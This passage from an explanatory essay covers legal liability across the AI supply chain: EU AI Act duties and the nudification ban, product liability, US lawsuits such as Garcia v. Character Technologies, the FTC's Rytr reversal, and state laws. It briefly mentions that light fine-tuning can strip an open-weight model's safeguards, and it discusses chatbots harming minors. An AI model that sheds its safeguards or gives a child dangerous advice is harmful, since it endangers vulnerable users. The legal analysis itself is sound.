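The tutoring company would stop being the provider of that system, but it would have to help the school comply. Under the amended Article 25, this includes supplying technical documents, describing the product's known limitations and ways it can fail, and giving the school access for testing. The company can avoid this duty by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody may turn the tutor into a high-risk system. Such a usage rule therefore has a legal effect even if the company never enforces it.

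A system's *intended purpose* depends on the provider's advertising and technical documents as well as its instructions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that many general-purpose AI companies promote their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, all of which relate to high-risk areas. It warns that under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), these companies may not be able to avoid the high-risk classification simply by excluding such uses in their terms of service.

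That limit seems sensible. If a company advertised its chatbot to teachers as a way to mark essays faster, but page twelve of its terms banned grading, its customers would reasonably believe the advertisement. The guidelines were a draft open for consultation in May 2026, and guidelines don't bind the courts, so companies can't yet be sure how clear an exclusion has to be.

### Modifying the model itself

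Many developers *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on their own examples. In theory, fine-tuning could make the tutoring company the provider of a new general-purpose model, with its own duties under Article 53. But under guidelines the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation that went into training the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* calls these cases exceptional.

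A calculation shows how far an ordinary developer is from the threshold. Suppose the original model has 100 billion parameters, or weights, and its training took 10²⁵ calculations. One-third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A common rule of thumb puts the calculations needed for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. If the tutoring company fine-tuned the model on a billion tokens of lessons, it would need

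6 × (100 billion) × (1 billion) = 6 × 10²⁰ calculations.

That is 0.006 percent of the original training. The company would have to do more than 5,000 times as much to reach the threshold.

The guideline spares small developers from documenting a model that somebody else built. But computation is a poor measure of danger, because a small amount of fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. A developer could remove most of an open-weight model's safeguards and remain far below the one-third threshold. It wouldn't become a model provider, though it could still be responsible for any product it built with the result.

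### The ban on nudification apps

Since December 2, 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that generate realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to global outrage over nude images made with Grok.

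A company may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to make such material. This clearly includes the apps that advertise their ability to undress women in photographs. The ban can also apply to a general product, such as a chatbot that edits pictures, if both of these conditions are met:

- People can foreseeably and repeatedly get the product to make such material without significant technical changes.
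- The product's provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this and to correct misuse.

This would probably cover an app like Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat, whose developer could have found out what it would produce by trying a simple request.

The introduction to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives examples of safeguards, including removing harmful material from training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting how people may use the system, detecting abuse, and letting people report images. A company doesn't need all of them; its safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A company that keeps control of its system, for instance by running it on a website, may also need to track misuse. If people find a way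 around the safeguards, it has to respond.

This comes closer than anything else in the Act to requiring a company to enforce a usage rule. Forbidding users to undress strangers in xAI's terms wouldn't be enough if Grok still did it on request. xAI would need safeguards that work, which could include detecting and blocking abusive users.

xAI's obligations are less clear when another company builds the app. The ban applies to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from models on their own. The app's developer is plainly responsible for the finished product, while xAI could argue that it supplied only a model. But only the model's maker can carry out several of the suggested safeguards, such as cleaning the training data. A cautious model provider would build the safeguards into the model and its API, which would also protect people from careless developers.

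The measure has some large gaps in practice, though Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, called it "an outright ban on AI nudification apps" in the Parliament's press release *AI Act*.

One limit of the ban is that it doesn't cover a realistic image of a partly dressed woman if it reveals no intimate parts, which include the buttocks. Many of the Grok pictures that caused the outrage put women in bikinis or underwear, so some of them would fall outside the ban. So would many of the bikini pictures that the Tech Transparency Project found in its app tests. Other laws, such as privacy laws, may still apply to these pictures.

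The ban also doesn't apply to most of the people who make these images. It forbids a deployer to use AI for this purpose, but someone acting privately isn't a deployer. A student who uses an app to make a fake nude of a classmate for fun therefore doesn't break the AI Act, though he may well commit a crime under national law. The company whose app he used can still be liable under the Act.

App stores aren't an obvious target either, since the ban applies to whoever first puts a system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it, and Apple usually lists apps made by other companies. Still, if a regulator ordered an app off the market, Apple would have little reason to keep it in the store.

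### Who enforces the Act

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems. But the Omnibus gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and for systems that are part of very large online platforms. The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, while a national authority supervises a tutoring app built on the same OpenAI model.

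This division could make a fault in the model harder to investigate, because a national authority examining the grading tool might need information that only OpenAI has. If the authority can't get that information, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever the Office considers relevant within 30 days. Regulators can trace a problem through several companies, while the tutoring company can see only what its own contract with OpenAI covers.

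The AI Office can request documents, test a model through its API and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market, which would affect every application built on it. Fines are the milder option:

| Violation | Maximum for large companies | Maximum for a small company with €600,000 in annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a ban, such as the one on nudification | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | €42,000 |
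| Breaking other main duties for AI systems, including disclosure | €15 million or 3 percent, whichever is higher | €18,000 |
| Giving authorities false or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1 percent, whichever is higher | €6,000 |

Fines for small and medium-sized companies are capped at the lower of the two amounts, so the figures in the last column are small. The tutoring company would have €600,000 in annual revenue if each of its 50,000 users paid €1 a month. A separate provision lets the Commission fine model providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of revenue, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. For a company with €30 billion in revenue, the maximum would be €900 million.

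Low maximum fines protect honest small companies from ruin, but they may not deter dishonest ones. An undressing app that earns €1 million a year risks a fine of at most €70,000, which it earns in about 26 days. An order to withdraw the app would matter more, unless the developer could bring it back under another name.

The Commission and national authorities started enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). By then, model providers had owed their customers documentation for a year without facing fines. Four months is a short time to complete a case, since the Commission must tell a model provider its preliminary findings and hear its response before fining it. The high-risk duties carry no penalties until December 2027.

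### How a developer can complain

A developer that thinks a model provider has broken the rules for general-purpose models can complain to the AI Office. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains the process. The developer emails a signed form, shows that it qualifies as a downstream provider, and describes the suspected violation, with evidence if possible. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but doesn't accept anonymous ones.

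The tutoring company could use this channel if OpenAI refused to explain a model's limitations. This would be risky, because the company would be accusing a supplier it can't easily do without. Confidentiality may not help much, since OpenAI might guess from the details who had complained.

The company couldn't use it for the problems developers complain about most. If OpenAI suspended the company's account by mistake, gave no reasons and ignored its appeal, the company would have no case under these rules, which cover documentation, copyright, training data and systemic risk. The Act neither requires a model provider to enforce its usage policy nor regulates how it does so.

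Anyone else who suspects a violation, including a parent, can complain to a national authority. Individuals and companies can also use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* for products that the AI Office supervises, such as ChatGPT. A complaint can lead to an investigation or a fine, but the Act doesn't entitle the complainant to compensation. The family of an injured pupil would have to seek compensation in court under other laws, such as the EU's Product Liability Directive.

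## Who answers in court

If a fifteen-year-old follows a starvation diet suggested by an AI tutor and ends up in hospital, the contract between the tutoring company and OpenAI doesn't limit whom the family can sue, because neither the pupil nor the parents signed it. The family can sue either company if the law makes that company responsible. The contract then affects only how the two companies share the cost.

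The EU has a new statute that expressly covers software and its components. In the United States, judges mostly apply older law case by case, and the best-known case settled before trial.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for certain harm caused by defective products, even if nobody was careless. It covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products stay under a 1985 directive whose definition of a product doesn't mention software. The old rules would probably still cover a tutor launched in 2025, though a major redesign might count as a new product.

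The new directive expressly covers software. The tutoring company is the manufacturer of its tutor because it developed the product and sells it under its own name. A *component* can be intangible, and the term includes a digital service the product needs for one of its functions. A model that runs on OpenAI's servers and writes the tutor's answers fits that description well.

Both companies can therefore be liable:

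- The tutoring company is liable if the tutor is defective, even if the fault lies in the model it chose to build in.
- OpenAI is liable if its model is defective and made the tutor defective.
- OpenAI escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the tutor's design or from the tutoring company's instructions to OpenAI.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. A children's tutor that writes a starvation diet on request would probably fail that test. It is harder to say whether the model is defective too, because the answer's danger depends partly on the user's age. If the tutor's developer stated in the system prompt that the users were children and the model answered anyway, the family would have a good case against OpenAI, but if the developer wrongly described them as adults,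 OpenAI could blame the tutor's design.

The family has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the company doesn't comply. It must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption. These rules help families who can't inspect a model, but under zero data retention, OpenAI may have no copy of the conversation to disclose. The family may then have to rely on the pupil's phone or the tutoring company's logs.

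Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence doesn't cover defects in software or updates the manufacturer still controls, so OpenAI couldn't avoid liability by showing that a later update caused the problem. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. The argument would be weak for a product like the Kumma teddy bear, because researchers found its faults by talking to it.

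### Sharing the bill in Europe

Suppose a court awards the family €500,000 and finds that both the model and the tutor were defective. The family can collect the full amount from either company. If the tutoring company has only €60,000, the family will presumably collect from OpenAI. OpenAI can then seek a contribution under national law or rely on the indemnity in its contract, but it can't recover more than the €60,000, so it bears at least €440,000. If only the tutor was defective, the family has no claim against OpenAI under the directive, and €440,000 of the award goes unpaid.

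A company can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person. But the directive mostly leaves companies free to divide the cost between themselves, so a provider may be able to pass its share back to a developer that can afford it. A company that builds a small supplier's software component into its product can't seek repayment from that supplier if it has agreed not to. This rule would help a start-up that sells a safety filter to OpenAI, but not a small tutoring company that buys a model from OpenAI.

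The directive can also make sellers liable. If a toy with an unknown maker, like the one the BBC tested, injured a child, the family could ask the shop to name a responsible company in the EU or the shop's own supplier. If the shop couldn't name either within a month, it would be liable.

Many breaches of a usage policy cause harm that the directive doesn't cover. It compensates for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A woman who loses her savings to a romance scam can't claim the money back under it, and a student whose essay an AI graded unfairly has no claim either. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds a commercial product on such software is still liable for that product.

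### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people chat with fictional characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which made both the app and its model, as well as the company's two founders and Google.

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a claim, so the ruling didn't find anyone responsible for the death.

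McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) explain that the court treated the app as a product for claims about its defects, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Under that approach, a missing age check could be a defect, but a chatbot's political opinion presumably couldn't. The companies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but the judge wasn't prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech.

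Garcia's claims against Google matter most for suppliers. Under the Florida law that the judge applied, a company that makes a component can be liable for harm from the finished product if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the company substantially participated in building the component into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied computing power without which the product would not have existed. Showing only that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had made public would not have been enough.

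The judge also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Google employees' research into the dangers of an earlier Google model, on which Garcia said Character.AI was built, could support the claim that Google knew. On substantial help, the judge distinguished a 2023 Supreme Court case about Twitter, whose services were open to everyone, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

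An ordinary API customer's relationship with OpenAI looks much more like the Twitter case. OpenAI sells the tutoring company a standard service and may not know what the tutor does, so an aiding-and-abetting claim would probably fail. A claim that the model itself was defective looks stronger, because it doesn't require a close relationship between the companies.

Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* argues that the ruling could bring the entire AI supply chain into court. That is possible, but the ruling came from one trial court and the facts were unusual. Character.AI began inside Google, which later licensed the company's technology and hired back key engineers, according to Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*.

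Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and denied making the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The National Law Review reports that the court denied a request to certify an early appeal in July 2025. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this case and several others. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the terms were undisclosed and the filings contained no admission of liability. The court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

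Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the app or anything Google supplied was defective. Other courts can follow the judge's reasoning but don't have to.

### Suing a model provider over another company's app

A lawsuit filed in March 2026 comes closer to the usual chain from model provider to developer to user. In *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), three Tennessee teenagers allege that someone used a phone app that relied on xAI's Grok to turn ordinary photographs of them into sexual images. They sued xAI but did not name the app or sue its developer.

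The plaintiffs argue that xAI produced the images itself. xAI runs Grok on its own servers, so every request sent through another company's app still goes to those servers. The plaintiffs call the app a "cut-out or middleman" that lets xAI profit from illegal uses while trying to avoid liability. If courts accepted this argument, a model provider could be liable for some outputs no matter how its contract divided responsibility. But the plaintiffs make several key allegations "on information and belief", which means they believe them but don't yet have proof.

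NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* reports that in July the plaintiffs added Stability AI to the suit because the app allegedly also used its image-generation tools. Stability AI releases open-weight models, so it generally can't see what people ask them to make. The plaintiffs argue that it could have limited what the models were able to produce.

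If an app uses several models, a victim may also struggle to prove which one made a particular image. The app's developer is probably the best source of that information, but may be difficult to sue because such companies are often abroad, according to the plaintiffs. This makes a large American model provider an attractive defendant even if the developer was more careless.

The newest lawsuits against OpenAI do not raise the question of how to divide responsibility, because OpenAI both makes the model and runs ChatGPT. A court can hold it responsible without deciding which role caused the harm. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed on October 13 and 14, eight of them by state attorneys general. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful.

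Litigants also still dispute whether product liability law applies to chatbots at all. Google argued in a May 2026 motion that chatbots' changing outputs aren't suitable targets for such claims, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). If higher courts agreed, families would also find it much harder to sue a model provider as the maker of a component.

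### The Rytr order and its withdrawal

When a user deceives other people with a tool, the company that made it may also have broken the law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, took two different positions on this within about a year.

Rytr sold an AI writing service that could draft customer reviews. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged in 2024 that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the tool's likely only use was to create fake ones. Rytr settled without a court ruling on whether it had broken the law, and the FTC's December 2024 order banned it from offering a service for generating reviews.

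The FTC withdrew the order in December 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported. The agency had new leadership, and the White House had told it to review orders that unduly burdened AI. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes three situations in which a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive:

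- It supplies deceptive marketing material that sellers then use.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to deceive people.

The FTC concluded that Rytr's case fitted none of them. The tool could help an honest customer draft a review, and the original complaint hadn't alleged that Rytr knew its users were deceiving anyone, or even that anyone had published the reviews. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, had objected that the same theory would condemn companies that make pencils, paper and smartphones.

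Ferguson's comparison works well for a tool whose maker never sees what people do with it, but less well for an online AI service, because the service receives every request. A pencil maker can't notice that one customer has written 10,000 restaurant reviews, but Rytr's records showed that some users had generated reviews in large numbers. That volume could have been a reason to ask those users what they were doing, though it doesn't prove deception by itself.

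A rule based on knowledge can also discourage monitoring. A model provider that reads flagged conversations may learn that a developer is running a scam and then risk liability if it does nothing. A provider that keeps no records is less likely to find out. The phrase "reason to know" reduces this problem because ignoring obvious signs may not be a defence. The *Garcia* court explained that aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, so carelessly missing the signs isn't enough. Strict product liability doesn't discourage monitoring in this way, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defect it knew nothing about.

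The withdrawal does not bind courts, and a future FTC could take a different view. For now, it suggests that the agency is unlikely to act against the maker of a general writing tool merely because some customers misuse it.

### Which companies do state laws cover?

Several new state laws apply to AI companies, but they give duties to different companies and deal with different harms.

| Law | Who it applies to | Main rule | Who enforces it |
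|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Have a protocol for conversations about suicide and self-harm, tell users about the AI where they could be misled, and add protections for known minors | People injured by a violation can sue |
| California AB 316, in force since January 2026 | Defendants that developed, modified or used AI | They can't argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously | Courts apply it in other lawsuits |
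| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models, with more duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish safety information and report critical incidents | Mainly the state attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | Mainly the state attorney general |

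SB 243 applies to whoever makes the companion chatbot available to users. For a talking toy like Kumma, that would probably be FoloToy rather than OpenAI. A company that supplies only the model has no duties under this law, even if it could fix a problem more easily.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to model developers but focus on catastrophic risks. SB 53, for example, addresses incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so one child's illness would fall far below its threshold.

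These laws could easily fail to cover harm caused by the tutoring app. An algebra tutor probably isn't a companion chatbot, so SB 243 wouldn't cover the tutoring company. If the tutor uses a cheap model from a large developer, SB 53 might require that developer to publish a safety framework, but not to stop the tutor from giving one pupil a starvation diet. A gateway between the two companies has no clear duties under either law.

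AB 316 applies to both companies but doesn't by itself make either liable. The family would still need a legal basis for its claim, such as negligence or a product defect. OpenAI couldn't argue that the model acted autonomously, but it could argue that the tutoring company caused the harm, and the tutoring company could blame OpenAI.

State laws could also face federal challenges. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the White House issued an executive order in December 2025 on federal preemption of state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so these laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them.

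### Who should bear the cost?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should fall on whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 children's apps use the same model and each could build a safety filter for $10,000, for a total of $10 million. If the model provider could build an equally good filter for all of them for $1 million, liability should fall on the provider so that it has a reason to build one. The tutoring company is in a better position to check users' ages.

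The main difficulty is that both companies may need to act to prevent harm. To prevent the starvation diet, the tutoring company may have to pass the pupil's age to the model, which must then respond to it properly. If only the cheapest avoider were liable, the family would have to guess which company a judge would choose. Calabresi recognised that the cheapest avoider can be hard to identify. In that case, he would place liability on whoever could most easily make a deal with the others to prevent the harm. Here that is probably the model provider, which already has a contract with each developer that buys from it directly.

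Another approach is to hold liable the company that can pay. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), the California judge Roger Traynor argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among its customers. Spreading a $500,000 award over the tutoring company's 50,000 users would cost each of them $10, nearly a year's subscription at $1 a month. A model provider with ten million customers could cover it with five cents from each. The economist Steven Shavell, in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), added that companies that can't pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to prevent it.

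George Priest, a law professor at Yale, objected in 1987 that liability is an expensive and unfair form of insurance. All customers pay the same higher price, but those with high incomes receive more when they are injured because they lose more earnings. A more serious objection here is that a developer may become careless if the model provider always pays. The provider could charge careless developers more or cut them off, but only if it knew which ones they were.

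Making both companies liable, as the EU directive does when both the model and the application are defective, spares the family from having to choose between them and gives each company a reason to take precautions. But a model provider that might have to pay for its customers' mistakes could refuse to serve small companies or drop lawful but risky apps, much as banks pressured Steam. The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman argued in *Gatekeepers* (1986) that making a supplier police wrongdoers works only if the supplier can stop them regardless of their alternatives. A scammer whom OpenAI cuts off can download an open-weight model. This limitation matters less for honest but careless companies, which account for much of the problem.

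For injuries like the pupil's, joint liability still seems better than either alternative, as long as the companies ultimately divide the cost according to what each controlled. That would require limits on indemnities, since a model provider could otherwise use its contract to pass its court-assigned share back to the developer. Lawmakers could also require developers of children's products to carry insurance, so small companies could pay their share. The premiums would keep some of them out of the market, but an app that is too expensive to insure may be too risky to offer to children.
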